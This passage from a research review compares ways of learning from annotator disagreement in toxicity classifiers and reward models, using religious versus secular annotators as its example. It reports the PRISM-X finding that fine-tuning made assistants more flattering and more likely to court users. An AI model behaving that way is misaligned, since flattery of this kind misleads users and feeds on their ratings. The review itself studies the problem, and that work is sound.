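Using every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than a majority vote did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all, even though an average, like a majority vote, hides disagreement by combining the ratings into a single label. This suggests a simpler explanation for most of the improvement.

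The majority vote was probably a poor method for this dataset. Each reply had 3.1 raters on average and the scale had five points, so often no rating had a majority. Ali and colleagues broke ties at random, which made the method similar to choosing one person's rating, and the two methods had similar results. The datasets also differed in size. Keeping every rating gave the models about three times as many labels as keeping one per reply. Raters disagreed on about 85% of replies, so the unanimous dataset must have been very small. The researchers do not describe any test with datasets of equal size.

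A model could ignore the most tolerant annotators and score better on this test, so a larger reduction in toxicity does not show that the model represents the annotators more fairly. Zhang and colleagues measured something closer to representation, and found that training reward models on every annotator's choice did not help the models recognise pairs on which people disagree.

Whose ratings the models learned from mattered less than several technical decisions:

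| Comparison | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings or men's | 0.035 |
| A five-point scale or a yes/no scale | 0.044 |
| Every rating or a majority vote | 0.084 |

An audit could easily mistake the effect of a rating scale for the effect of the people who used it.

### A direct test of religiosity

No published study appears to have trained reward models on labels divided by how religious the annotators are. In a related test, *EVALUESTEER* (2025) gives reward models a description of a user's values and checks whether they choose the reply that suits that user. In one example, a user to whom God is not important asks "Should I believe in God?" This measures how well a reward model follows a description, but it does not vary the annotators whose labels trained the model.

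Researchers could start with *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), whose participants include hundreds of non-religious people and hundreds of Christians. They could train one reward model on each group's choices, with the same base model and the same number of comparisons. Comparing individuals would be much harder. *Drift* (2025) points out that each participant supplied at most 50 examples, too few for a reliable personal reward model.

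PRISM is useful here because its participants received no guidelines on what makes a reply good, so their scores reflect their own standards more than a developer's. But it records religious affiliation, not religiosity. Kirk and colleagues let people describe their religion in their own words and counted anyone who mentioned Christianity as a Christian, so the group includes both devout people and people who belonged to the religion but did not believe in it.

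Researchers could partly fix that problem by contacting some participants again and asking how important religion is in their lives. *PRISM-X* (2026) brought back 530 of the participants for a second study. If Christians returned at the same rate as everyone else, about 170 of the 530 would be Christian, which is a small group to split further by how important religion is to them.

Participants also wrote their own prompts, so a model trained on Christians' choices would learn from different conversations as well as different people. Kirk and colleagues did find some overlap, such as a cluster of prompts asking "Does God exist?", but only seven religious and seven irreligious people had contributed to it, which is far too few to train on. Toxic replies were also rare. OpenAI's moderation software flagged only 162 of the 68,371 model replies, so two reward models trained on PRISM could agree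 about toxicity simply because neither was trained on much of it.

Kumar and colleagues' survey avoids several of these problems because it records religiosity alongside about 538,000 toxicity ratings. Researchers could pair comments that the same person rated differently and treat the one they rated less toxic as the preferred text. They could then train one reward model on pairs from very religious participants and another on pairs from non-religious ones. This test would need no new annotators, although the texts are social media comments rather than chatbot replies.

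A stronger experiment would show religious and non-religious annotators the same pairs of chatbot replies, with the same instructions. Some pairs should include swearing, jokes about religion or insults to different groups, and others should answer ordinary requests, for comparison. Researchers would need to ask annotators about their religiosity, affiliation, politics and moral attitudes before labelling begins, and balance the religious and non-religious annotators on age, education and politics as far as possible.

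They could then train reward models for both groups on both Llama and Gemma. Comparing the groups on one base model would show the annotators' effect, and comparing Llama with Gemma within one group would show the base model's effect. The researchers should also repeatedly split the same annotators into random halves and train reward models on each half. Religiosity would matter only if splitting them by religiosity changed the scores more than nearly all the random splits did. New annotators from both groups could then judge new pairs, to check whether each reward model predicts its own group's judgments better.

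Kumar and colleagues' odds ratio of 1.84 gives a rough idea of the effect to look for. If it applied to choices between replies, the score gap for a contested pair would differ by log(1.84), or 0.61, between a reward model trained only on very religious annotators and one trained only on non-religious annotators. Ordinary annotator pools are mixed, so the effect would be smaller. If 55% of non-religious annotators preferred the ruder reply, raising the very religious share of a pool from 30% to 50% would change the gap by only about 0.12, which an experiment able to detect a difference of 0.61 could easily miss.

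## Can a classifier learn from disagreement instead of a majority vote?

A classifier can learn from annotators' disagreement, usually without getting worse at predicting the majority label. Its predictions then come somewhat closer to the actual spread of opinion. But no method reliably identifies which comments will divide people, and researchers have rarely tested these classifiers on people whose labels were not in the training data.

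### Training on soft labels

Comment B, from the earlier example of aggregation, got the rating "Not at all toxic" from three annotators and "Extremely toxic" from two. Suppose it is a crude joke about a priest, and the two who objected are very religious. A majority vote makes it "not toxic". If q is the classifier's predicted probability that the joke is toxic, training on that label reduces

loss = −log(1 − q)

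which is lowest when q is 0. The two objections have no effect.

Soft-label training keeps the same input, the text, but changes the target to 40% toxic:

loss = −0.4 log q − 0.6 log(1 − q)

This loss is lowest when q is 0.4, for the same reason that a reward model's predicted preference settles at the pooled rate. It equals the average of the losses on the five labels, so a developer who trains on each label separately gets the same result.

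In 2021 Fornaciari and colleagues trained a model to predict soft labels as an extra task alongside the usual single label. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) reports that this improved performance even on part-of-speech tagging, where there is less room for opinion. But a soft label still doesn't show which annotators objected.

### One output per annotator

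Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues train a classifier to predict each annotator's label separately. A shared part, the language model BERT, turns a text into 768 numbers, and a small output layer for each annotator, called a head, turns those numbers into that person's predicted label. For the joke, two heads have the target "toxic" and three have "not toxic", and the loss is the sum of the five heads' losses. The joke doesn't directly train the heads of annotators who didn't label it, but every label helps to train the shared part. The finished classifier predicts every annotator's label for any text, and a developer can still take a majority vote of those predictions.

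The researchers tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled for hate speech by about three of 18 annotators. The classifier with heads predicted the majority label slightly better than an ordinary one (an F1 of 59.5 against 57.3). The two classifiers gave different labels to 1,945 posts, and the classifier with heads matched the annotators' majority on about two thirds of these. Most of its advantage came from harmless posts that the ordinary classifier had flagged, often because they contained a slur or named a social group.

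The multi-head classifier also scored 63.2 on individual annotators' labels, but Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues did not test the ordinary classifier on those labels, so the score doesn't show an improvement. A clearer benefit is that disagreement among the heads tracked disagreement among annotators better than an ordinary classifier's confidence did.

### Choosing a jury

In most moderation decisions, it matters who disagrees as well as how many people do. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) therefore lets the developer decide whose predicted ratings count. Its model predicts an annotator's rating from the text, the annotator's identity and the groups the annotator belongs to. According to Xu and Jurgens, the loss for such models is usually cross-entropy or squared error, summed over every pair of annotator and text.

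The developer then specifies a jury, such as twelve people, four of them very religious. The software draws matching annotators at random from the dataset, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with new juries and reports the median of the averages.

Suppose the model predicts that every very religious annotator would rate the joke 3 on the scale from 0 to 4, and that everyone else would rate it 0.5. A 12-member jury with four very religious members then averages 1.3, below the cut-off of 2 for "toxic". The average rises to 1.96 with seven such members and 2.2 with eight. The software can also search for the smallest change to the jury that reverses the verdict, which here means giving four more seats to very religious annotators.

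Jury learning predicted individual jurors' ratings in Kumar and colleagues' dataset with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a classifier trained on combined labels. Much of that gain may come from learning how strict each person is in general. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which a fixed adjustment for each person made an ordinary classifier's scores far more accurate at predicting individuals' ratings.

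They also asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white jurors that the dataset would supply by default, and they changed 14% of the classifier's verdicts. This shows that the choice of jury affects the verdicts, but not that the new verdicts were better. The method leaves the developer to decide who should sit on a jury, which is a question of values.

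### Predicting the ratings of the group under attack

*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) describes a system that predicts how the people a comment targets would rate it. One model, built on GPT-2, reads the comment and generates the name of the group it might harm. Another, built on RoBERTa, predicts an annotator's rating from the comment and a written description of the annotator, including their age, politics, how important religion is to them and their experiences online. Its loss is the squared error, so predicting a 1 for someone who rated the comment 4 gives a loss of 9. The system then finds annotators whose descriptions match the targeted group and reports their predicted ratings.

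The descriptions reduced the average error for individual ratings from 0.88 to 0.69 points on Kumar and colleagues' data. The full system also predicted the average rating given by members of the targeted groups 22% better than a model that used only the text.

Some of this improvement may come from the model recognising individual annotators, a problem Orlikowski and colleagues found with demographic descriptions in other datasets. Fewer than 9% of the different sets of answers belonged to more than one annotator, so nearly every description identified one person. Giving the model an ID number instead of a description made its predictions worse (0.92), which is evidence against this explanation. But Fleisig and colleagues suspect that their language model makes poor use of ID numbers because they carry no meaning as words.

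The method would also fail on the joke about the priest. The joke targets priests or Catholics, but Kumar and colleagues' survey didn't ask about religious affiliation, so the software couldn't identify Catholic annotators to predict their ratings. The 22% is therefore not evidence that the method works for religious groups.

### Scoring a model when there is no right answer

If the test counts only majority labels, a model is scored as wrong when its prediction matches the two objectors' label. Gordon and colleagues cite a toxicity classifier whose AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.73 when the test also counted people outside the majority.

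A series of public competitions called Learning with Disagreements, or LeWiDi, has developed alternatives. In its 2025 edition, which Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe, teams could predict the distribution of labels, each annotator's own label, or both. For yes/no labels, the organisers measured the error in a distribution with the Manhattan distance, which adds up the errors in the two shares:

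distance = 2 × |predicted share − actual share|

A distance of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. If a model predicts that 30% of annotators will call the joke toxic and 40% do, the distance is 0.2. The organisers used the Wasserstein distance for rating scales, as Elle did for ordered poll answers. For individual annotators' yes/no labels, they used the share of labels the model got wrong.

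The 2023 edition scored distributions with cross-entropy, the loss used in soft-label training. Cross-entropy is awkward as a score because a perfect prediction gets 0.67 for the joke but 0 for a unanimous comment, so the average depends on how divided the annotators were. It also gives different scores to errors of the same size. For the joke, predictions of 20% and 60% both miss the correct 40% by 20 points, but they score 0.78 and 0.75.

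The two kinds of test can give opposite results, as three possible predictions for the joke show:

| Who the model predicts will object | Manhattan distance | Individual labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.8 | 40% |
| The two people who did object | 0 | 0% |
| Two of the other three | 0 | 80% |

The last prediction has the right distribution but is wrong about four of the five people. This could also happen with real data, such as the British tweets about immigration. When all three Muslim immigrants saw hate in a tweet and none of the other three annotators did, the soft label was 50%. A model that predicted 50% would get a perfect distance score even if it had not learned which group objected.

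An average can also hide errors about a small minority. Suppose 10% of annotators are very religious and 80% of them flag jokes about clergy, while 20% of everyone else does, so the true share is 26%. A model that predicts a 20% chance for every annotator has a distance of only 0.12. If its predictions are converted to yes-or-no labels, it predicts "not toxic" for everyone, which matches 74% of all labels but only 20% of those from very religious annotators. Even accuracy per annotator therefore has to be reported separately for each group.

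### Where the methods stand in 2026

Researchers who model disagreement first predicted individual annotators' labels and have more recently turned to groups and whole distributions of labels, according to Xu and Jurgens. The most successful models use what they call partial pooling, which treats annotators as different but related. When someone has labeled only a few items, the model can also use labels from similar people. Few models predict full distributions yet.

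*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) tested a new form of partial pooling on part of Kumar and colleagues' data. The model turns an annotator's traits, including how important religion is to them, into a list of numbers. Training moves the lists of people who agree on a comment closer together and those of people who disagree further apart. For the joke, the two objectors' lists would move towards each other and away from the other three. The model combines an annotator's list with the text to predict that person's label.

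It had an F1 of 0.645 for individual labels, compared with 0.543 for a model with one head per annotator and 0.486 for one trained on majority labels. The last comparison depends heavily on the language model that processes the text:

| Language model | Trained on majority labels | With annotators' traits |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.486 | 0.645 |
| BERT | 0.593 | 0.629 |
| RoBERTa | 0.613 | 0.645 |

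Using annotators' traits probably does help, but much less than the main comparison suggests. With Sentence-BERT, the model trained on majority labels was hardly better than guessing. When it flagged a comment, the annotator had called it toxic 45.3% of the time, compared with 44.7% across all test labels. The advantage of using traits was 0.159 with Sentence-BERT, but only 0.03 to 0.04 with the other two language models. An F1 of 0.645 is also less impressive than it looks, because flagging every comment would score 0.618.

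The new model's F1 was 0.702 for very religious annotators and 0.554 for those who said religion was not important to them. This gap doesn't show that the model predicts religious annotators' labels better, because F1 tends to be higher for people who flag more comments. For example, a classifier that flagged everything would score 0.71 for a group that flags 55% of comments and 0.57 for one that flags 40%.

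Zhang and Çöltekin also found that annotators' nearest neighbours in the model shared their answer about religion 1.74 times as often as expected by chance. They interpret such clustering as a sign that a trait is linked to people's judgements. But the model builds each person's position from their traits, so people with the same traits would start close together even if religion had no effect on labels. Comparing the clustering before and after training would show how much of it comes from the labels.

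The 2025 LeWiDi competition had no toxicity data, but its irony dataset posed a similar problem, with 506 annotators and about five labels for each exchange. The winning system had a Manhattan distance of 0.422, compared with 0.518 for always predicting the most common distribution. Its advantage was smaller on individual labels. It got 28.9% of them wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label, which no other team clearly beat.

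The winning system was a large language model prompted with as many of an annotator's earlier labels as would fit. These examples produced large gains, whereas demographics made almost no difference. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, came second overall with a similar approach that used ten examples per annotator. The top three teams all predicted each annotator's label first, then combined the predictions into a distribution. Modelling individual annotators therefore doesn't seem to make a system worse at predicting how many of them will disagree.

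### Errors where annotators disagree

In *What Majority Labels Hide* (November 2026), Bazaid and Zubiaga compared majority labels, soft labels and one head per annotator on the same comments. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled every comment in that dialect for sexism, and they disagreed on 34% of the comments. The researchers trained two Arabic language models on these labels and also gave the comments to larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

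GPT-5.6 Terra and the models trained on majority labels disagreed with the majority label on 30% to 45% of contested comments and 9% to 23% of unanimous ones. On a contested comment, one of the three annotators also disagrees with the majority, so the models' error rate there is close to the one-third rate of an annotator picked at random.

Learning from disagreement didn't clearly change how well the models predicted the majority label. It reduced the average Manhattan distance between predictions and annotators' labels from 0.508 with majority labels to 0.486 with soft labels and 0.470 with separate heads, though most of the individual differences could be due to chance. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' labels on contested comments in seven of eight comparisons, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six.

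A model's predictions can move closer to the annotators' votes on average because it has become less confident in general, without it learning which comments divide people. Suppose it lowers its prediction that a comment is sexist from 90% to 75%. The new prediction is closer to the vote if two of the three annotators called the comment sexist (67%), but further from it if all three did (100%).

The models were poor at identifying the contested comments. Given one contested and one unanimous comment, the trained models ranked the contested one as more uncertain 58% to 67% of the time. A simple model based on word counts did so 59% to 60% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

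Some of this failure may come from having only three votes. If 10% of all speakers of a dialect would call a comment sexist, three random speakers will split on it 27% of the time. If opinion is evenly divided, three speakers will agree by chance 25% of the time. Even a model that predicted the population's opinion exactly would often be wrong about which comments were "contested".

The best way to predict the distribution of labels was to ask GPT-5.6 Terra how many of the three annotators would call a comment sexist. On the combined test set, this gave a distance of 0.398 (lower is better), compared with 0.445 for the best trained model and 0.467 when GPT-5.6 Terra answered only yes or no.

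GPT-5.6 Terra also wrongly flagged religious content as sexist. Among 89 comments that it wrongly flagged but both trained models got right, the largest category, with 35 comments, was religious advice or rules about modesty, such as a comment telling a woman that the hijab is an obligation for Muslims. All three annotators had labeled 23 of those 35 as not sexist. The prompt included the annotators' definition of sexism, so a different definition doesn't explain the errors. The trained models instead missed some sexist statements about women's duties, including one that a wife's duty is to obey and raise children.

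These mistakes also affected which annotators each model agreed with. GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with the two stricter Moroccan annotators on 83% to 85% of comments and with the most lenient one on 73%. The trained models agreed with all three about equally. Bazaid and Zubiaga didn't compare annotators by religion, and their nine annotators are too few to represent three countries. But a platform that relied on GPT-5.6 Terra might remove religious advice that many local readers find acceptable.

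### Cost, few labels and new annotators

Predicting each annotator's labels takes little extra computing if the annotators share most of the model. On the Gab posts, training took 20.5 minutes with majority labels, 22.3 minutes with a head for each of the 18 annotators and 158.4 minutes with a separate model for each. Each head has about 1,500 adjustable numbers and BERT has about 110 million, so even 3,500 heads would make the model only 5% larger.

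A shortage of labels is a bigger problem for separate heads. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also tried them on a dataset of emotions with 82 annotators, some of whom had no positive examples of a given emotion. The heads improved predictions of the majority label for only two of six emotions. With only the 53 annotators who had more than 1,000 labels, the heads improved predictions for four emotions, though the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. In Zhang and Çöltekin's experiment, annotators had about seven training labels each on average, far too few to train a head.

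*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes a method that clusters annotators who tend to agree and trains the model to predict each cluster's label. The method performed better than both majority voting and modelling every annotator separately, and it needed less computing than modelling them separately. The clusters are based only on the labels, so the method needs no information about anyone's religion or politics. A religious minority would get its own cluster only if its members tended to give the same labels.

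Having few labels per comment matters less in training, because a model can learn from many similar comments, but it makes scores hard to interpret. Suppose 40% of the population finds the joke toxic and a model predicts exactly 40%. Its Manhattan distance from the labels of five random annotators will still average 0.33. A researcher who doesn't allow for this could mistake an excellent model for a mediocre one.

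The objection about new annotators has the weakest answer. A model with a separate head for each annotator has none for a new annotator. All the annotators in the 2025 LeWiDi test data also appeared in the training data, as did all of Bazaid and Zubiaga's. Zhang and Çöltekin kept training and test comments separate but not the annotators, and about two thirds of their test annotators also had labels in the training data. Models that use annotators' traits can make predictions for new annotators, but when Orlikowski and colleagues tested this, demographics hardly helped.

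Asking newcomers for a few labels looks more promising, since Ignatev and colleagues' system used only ten examples per person. A moderation service could ask a new user to rate ten comments in a couple of minutes. To test whether ten labels are enough, researchers could leave some annotators out of training, then measure how quickly errors fall as the model receives five, ten and twenty of their labels.

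## Can reward models represent more than one set of values?

Researchers have developed several reward model designs that can represent more than one set of values. Most of the impressive results come from simulated annotators, but real people's choices have been much harder to predict. None of the main tests compares how religious and secular people judge toxic replies. Even if a reward model represents both views, someone still has to decide which reply an assistant should give.

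In the earlier example, 80% of secular annotators but only 10% of very religious ones preferred the rude joke about a priest to the joke about a parrot. An ordinary reward model learned only the pooled preference rate of 59%.

### A range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved that ordinary reward models rank replies by Borda count, also proposed an alternative called distributional preference learning. Their reward model outputs a mean score μ and a spread σ for each reply. A wide spread means that people value the reply very differently. For each choice of A over B, training reduces

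loss = −log Φ((μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. Another version, the categorical one, replaces the bell curve with a probability for each of several fixed scores.

The 59% alone can't reveal the spread, because a small gap with narrow spreads fits it as well as a large gap with wide ones. Comparisons with other replies help. Suppose the parrot joke beats a flat refusal 98% of the time, but the rude joke beats the refusal only 75% of the time. If the parrot joke and the refusal both have a spread of 1, the rude joke needs a spread of about 6.4 to fit all three rates. A developer can then rank the replies by their means or, more cautiously, by a low point in each distribution:

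| | Mean | Spread | 30th percentile | 1st percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude joke | 1.5 | 6.4 | −1.9 | −13.5 |
| Parrot joke | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −2.3 |
| Refusal | −2.9 | 1 | −3.4 | −5.2 |

The rude joke has the highest mean, but the parrot joke ranks first at the 30th percentile. At the 1st percentile, the rude joke ranks below the refusal, although 75% of annotators prefer the joke. The chosen percentile therefore determines how few annotators can block a reply by objecting to it.

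The example works only because it assumes a spread for two of the replies. Comparisons alone don't determine the spreads in the bell-curve version. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* addresses this by adding coarse labels of each reply's quality.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their design on HH-RLHF, which mixes choices made for helpfulness with choices made for harmlessness. Using mean scores, the categorical version ranked the harmful reply higher on 32.1% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model. Ranking by the 1st percentile instead reduced this to 13.4% without making the model worse at picking helpful replies to harmless requests. Predicting a range of scores helped only when combined with this more cautious ranking.

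The spreads also showed a conflict in the data. In the bell-curve version, differences between replies accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned only from helpfulness choices, and 77% when it learned only from harmlessness choices. When it learned from both, the share fell to 53%, and the rest came from disagreement about the same reply. But the conflict was between two sets of instructions. Religious and secular annotators who follow the same instructions would probably differ less, and a wide spread wouldn't show which group objected.

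### Learning from a user's earlier choices

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, designed a reward model that gives different users different scores. One part of it, the encoder, turns a few of a user's earlier choices into a list of numbers, z. The other part scores each reply in the light of z. Training maximises

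average log P(the user's choice, given z) − distance between the inferred z and a standard distribution

The first term favours accurate predictions. The second, a measure called KL divergence, stops the encoder from drawing strong conclusions from little evidence.

If a user's earlier choices resemble those of very religious annotators, the reward gap between the rude joke and the parrot joke could be −2.20, which predicts a 10% chance that the user prefers the rude joke. If they resemble those of secular annotators, the gap could be 1.39, which predicts an 80% chance. Users don't have to state their religion, but z could become a proxy for it.

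In one test with two simulated users, one always preferred the more helpful reply and the other the more honest one. The new design predicted 74.8% of their choices, compared with 49.8% for an ordinary reward model and 49.6% for a distributional one. With four simulated users, the figures were 61.5%, 53.5% and 52.9%. The ordinary model did badly partly because Poddar and colleagues had removed the pairs on which all the simulated users agreed. With two users, that left only pairs on which they disagreed, and a single score can't predict more than half of those choices correctly.

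The new design kept its advantage when the researchers reversed 25% of the answers it used to infer a user's type. Real people may be about that unreliable. Ten participants who repeated their comparisons gave the same answer 68% of the time, which is the rate expected if each answer had a 20% chance of being reversed.

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, describe each user as a mixture of a few typical users, called prototypes. Each prototype has an ideal point, which represents the kind of reply it likes best, and

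user's ideal point = w₁ × prototype 1 + w₂ × prototype 2 + …

where the weights w add up to 1. Training adjusts the prototypes and weights so that the replies a user chose lie closer to that user's ideal point than the ones they rejected.

Suppose the parrot joke is at 0 on a scale of crudeness and the rude joke is at 1. The secular prototype's ideal point is 0.8 and the devout prototype's is 0.1. An even mixture of the two has an ideal point of 0.45, which is closer to the parrot joke, so that joke ranks higher. A user who is 60% secular has an ideal point of 0.52 and narrowly prefers the rude joke. For a new user, the software only has to learn how much weight to give each prototype, which takes fewer choices from the user than training a new reward model.

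Chen and colleagues added colour filters to pictures to create two artificial groups with different tastes. PAL predicted 95.2% of these groups' choices, compared with 75.4% for a model that treated everyone alike. But adding prototypes made little difference on real annotators' choices between summaries of Reddit posts, where PAL predicted 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten.

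Chen and colleagues blame the way the summary data was collected. Its annotators followed strict instructions, and the project kept only those who agreed well enough with the researchers. OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT's labellers may have had a similar effect. People may also not differ much over summaries. In either case, a better reward model can't recover opinions that are missing from the data.

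### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a separate reward model for each group of annotators, without needing to know the groups in advance. Their software assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on its own annotators and repeats until the groups settle. It then trains the assistant to maximise

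lowest average reward of any group − beta × distance from the reference model

At each step, the assistant learns from the reward model of whichever group is currently worst off.

The table shows results for two simulated groups with conflicting preferences. Accuracy is how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices. The win rate is how often GPT-4, judging by a group's preferences, chose the trained assistant's reply over the original assistant's.

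| Training (majority : minority) | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model, 1:1 | 67% | 70% | 56% | 52% |
| Single reward model, 2:1 | 73% | 49% | 58% | 44% |
| Single reward model, 6:1 | 72% | 45% | 55% | 48% |
| Single reward model, 10:1 | 72% | 42% | 55% | 45% |
| MaxMin | – | – | 58% | 60% |

A two-to-one majority was enough to make the single reward model useless for the minority. MaxMin raised the minority's win rate without lowering the majority's, and results were similar for two other pairs of groups. But the win rates come from only 50 prompts, so each has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators whose choices trained the reward models.

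Finding the worst-off group requires a common scale, but Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point. If every score in one group's reward model rose by 10, that group might never count as worst off. In the joke example, secular annotators favour the rude joke by 1.39 and very religious ones favour the parrot joke by 2.20. If the parrot joke scores 0 for both groups, religious annotators lose whenever the assistant tells the rude joke, so the best assistant always tells the parrot joke. If the rude joke scores 0 for both, secular annotators lose whenever it tells the parrot joke, so the best assistant always tells the rude one. (Both results ignore the penalty for moving away from the reference model.)

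A developer could instead measure each group's gain over the reference model. If the reference model tells each joke half the time, any change makes one group worse off, so the best assistant by this measure behaves the same as the reference model.

MaxMin is more useful when some reply suits both groups. In a smaller experiment, 80% of simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. The single reward model led to positive but long reviews, while MaxMin led to positive, short ones. Groups of real users may be harder to define. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out that group-based methods usually need stable, coherent groups, but people's preferences change and it can be unclear which group they belong to.

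### Evening out the scores

Li and colleagues, whose audit compared reward models' agreement with different groups, also propose a repair called FaRM (Fair Reward Modeling). They fine-tune an existing reward model on pairs of answers that GPT-4o wrote in the names of different groups, and minimise

loss = (1 − λ) × average of (score of answer 1 − score of answer 2)² + λ × (change in the model's parameters)²

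The first term pushes the two scores together, and the second keeps the reward model close to its original version. The setting λ balances the two terms.

If the rude joke represented what secular users prefer and the parrot joke what religious users prefer, FaRM would reduce the gap between the two jokes from 0.36 towards 0. The assistant would then tell each joke about as often as the reference model does. This removes the preference for one group's answer, but it doesn't teach the reward model what either group wants.

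In a reward model based on Llama, FaRM reduced the average gap in agreement across nine attributes, including religion, from 5.5 to 3.1 percentage points. But the model's average score on four tests of ordinary ability fell from 90.9 to 82.3 out of 100, although Li and colleagues call the loss in performance slight. Its safety score also fell, from 92.7 to 87.5, which is worrying because the model is meant to discourage toxic replies.

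Li and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model that gave every reply the same score would satisfy the first term perfectly. Smaller gaps alone therefore do not show that a model has become fairer. Their better evidence of fairness is that agreement improved for groups that the original model had matched poorly, while agreement sometimes fell slightly for groups that it had matched well.

### Describing the user in the prompt

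Describing the user to an existing reward model would take fewer resources. Elle tried this with the seven reward models from the opinion-poll audit, using three kinds of description: a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of a group, and a survey question followed by the group's answer. The descriptions covered twelve traits, including religion.

Most of the reward models' scores matched a group's poll answers less well when the prompt described that group. The effects were statistically significant but small, with effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.15. In another test, descriptions made two of five models more likely to reward stereotypes and one less likely. Elle found no evidence that describing a group reliably removes a reward model's biases.

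Several of these models may have scored all the poll answers about equally, in which case adding a description would make little difference. The models are also older and had probably seen few such descriptions in training. A reward model trained on people's real choices, along with descriptions of those people, might respond better.

### Evidence from real annotators

The strongest recent evidence concerns which replies annotators get to compare. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If the language model writes only secular replies, annotators can't express this preference through their choices.

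To see how common the problem is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies to everyday requests, such as travel questions. Some replies expressed secular values and others traditional ones, which include religious beliefs. Another set of requests contrasted self-expression with economic and physical security.

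People's preferences varied widely in all five countries, but 21 language models answering in English nearly always favoured secular values and self-expression. That range covered only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four replies to the same request, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional reply. Asking for four replies "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

Varying the replies also made a large difference to training. Zhang, Milli and colleagues took requests from PRISM and had GPT-4o pick the replies that best fitted a particular value, such as traditionalism. Fine-tuning on its picks from ordinary replies hardly moved a language model towards that value. When the replies were deliberately varied, the fine-tuned model fitted the value better than the original model in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both picked the replies and judged the results,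 so this test doesn't show that a model can learn real people's preferences.

The researchers then collected real choices for a public dataset called Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same replies, so researchers can see how their opinions differ.

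PRISM's participants scored every reply from 1 to 100, while Community Alignment's annotators only picked their favourite of four (*What do Reward Models Memorize?*, 2026). This gives PRISM one advantage for studying offence, because if someone picks the parrot joke, Community Alignment doesn't record whether they found the rude joke almost as funny or deeply offensive.

Predicting what a particular person will prefer is still difficult. In *P-GenRM* (2026), an ordinary reward model fine-tuned for the task correctly predicted about 63% of PRISM users' preferences at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. A personalized model has to improve on that accuracy with very little data, since the 1,287 PRISM users in *One Adapts to Any* (2026) averaged only six conversations each.

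*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) tested small reward models on replies tailored to a user. The models' scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with people's ratings, and stronger language models acting as judges did about as well. Trained annotators also agreed only moderately about these replies.

In *PRISM-X*, real people judged assistants fine-tuned on PRISM data, including one that adapted to each user's earlier feedback. Fine-tuning made the assistants wordier, more flattering and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. People rewarded these traits in short tests, so a high rating doesn't show that an assistant reflects someone's values. Simulated users roughly reproduced the overall ranking of the assistants, but they predicted a person's individual judgements much less well than that person's own repeated answers did. This is a good reason to discount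 the results Poddar, Chakraborty and their colleagues got from simulated users.

Little of this evidence concerns religion or toxicity. The scale from secular to traditional values comes closest to measuring religion, but it also covers traditional beliefs that aren't religious. The requests also weren't chosen to test what people find offensive. *MixDPO* (2026) breaks down its PRISM results by age, gender, education and employment but not by religion, which PRISM also records. HH-RLHF's harmlessness choices come closest to toxicity, but they don't show how religious and secular annotators differed.

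### Choosing one reply

Even if a reward model predicted both groups' reactions perfectly, the assistant would still have to give one reply. The table shows invented ratings, from 0 to 10, that each group gives three possible jokes. The example assumes that 30% of users are very religious and that a 7 means the same to everyone.

| | Secular users | Very religious users | Average | Worst-off group |
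|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude joke about a priest | 9 | 2 | 6.9 | 2 |
| Gentle joke about a priest | 7 | 6 | 6.7 | 6 |
| Joke about a parrot | 4 | 8 | 5.2 | 4 |

The rude joke has the best average, but the gentle one is best for the worst-off group. If the assistant can choose separately for each user, secular users get the rude joke and very religious users get the parrot joke, for an average of 8.7.

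The average depends on the mix of users. Once more than a third of users are very religious, the gentle joke has the higher average. The worst-off rule picks the gentle joke whether very religious users make up 30% or 1%. This protects small minorities, but it also gives a very small group as much power as a large one.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes a jury of personal reward models, each combining the same few reward models in different proportions. As with jury learning for classifiers, the outcome depends on whose models are on the jury.

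### When a personal fit would harm someone else

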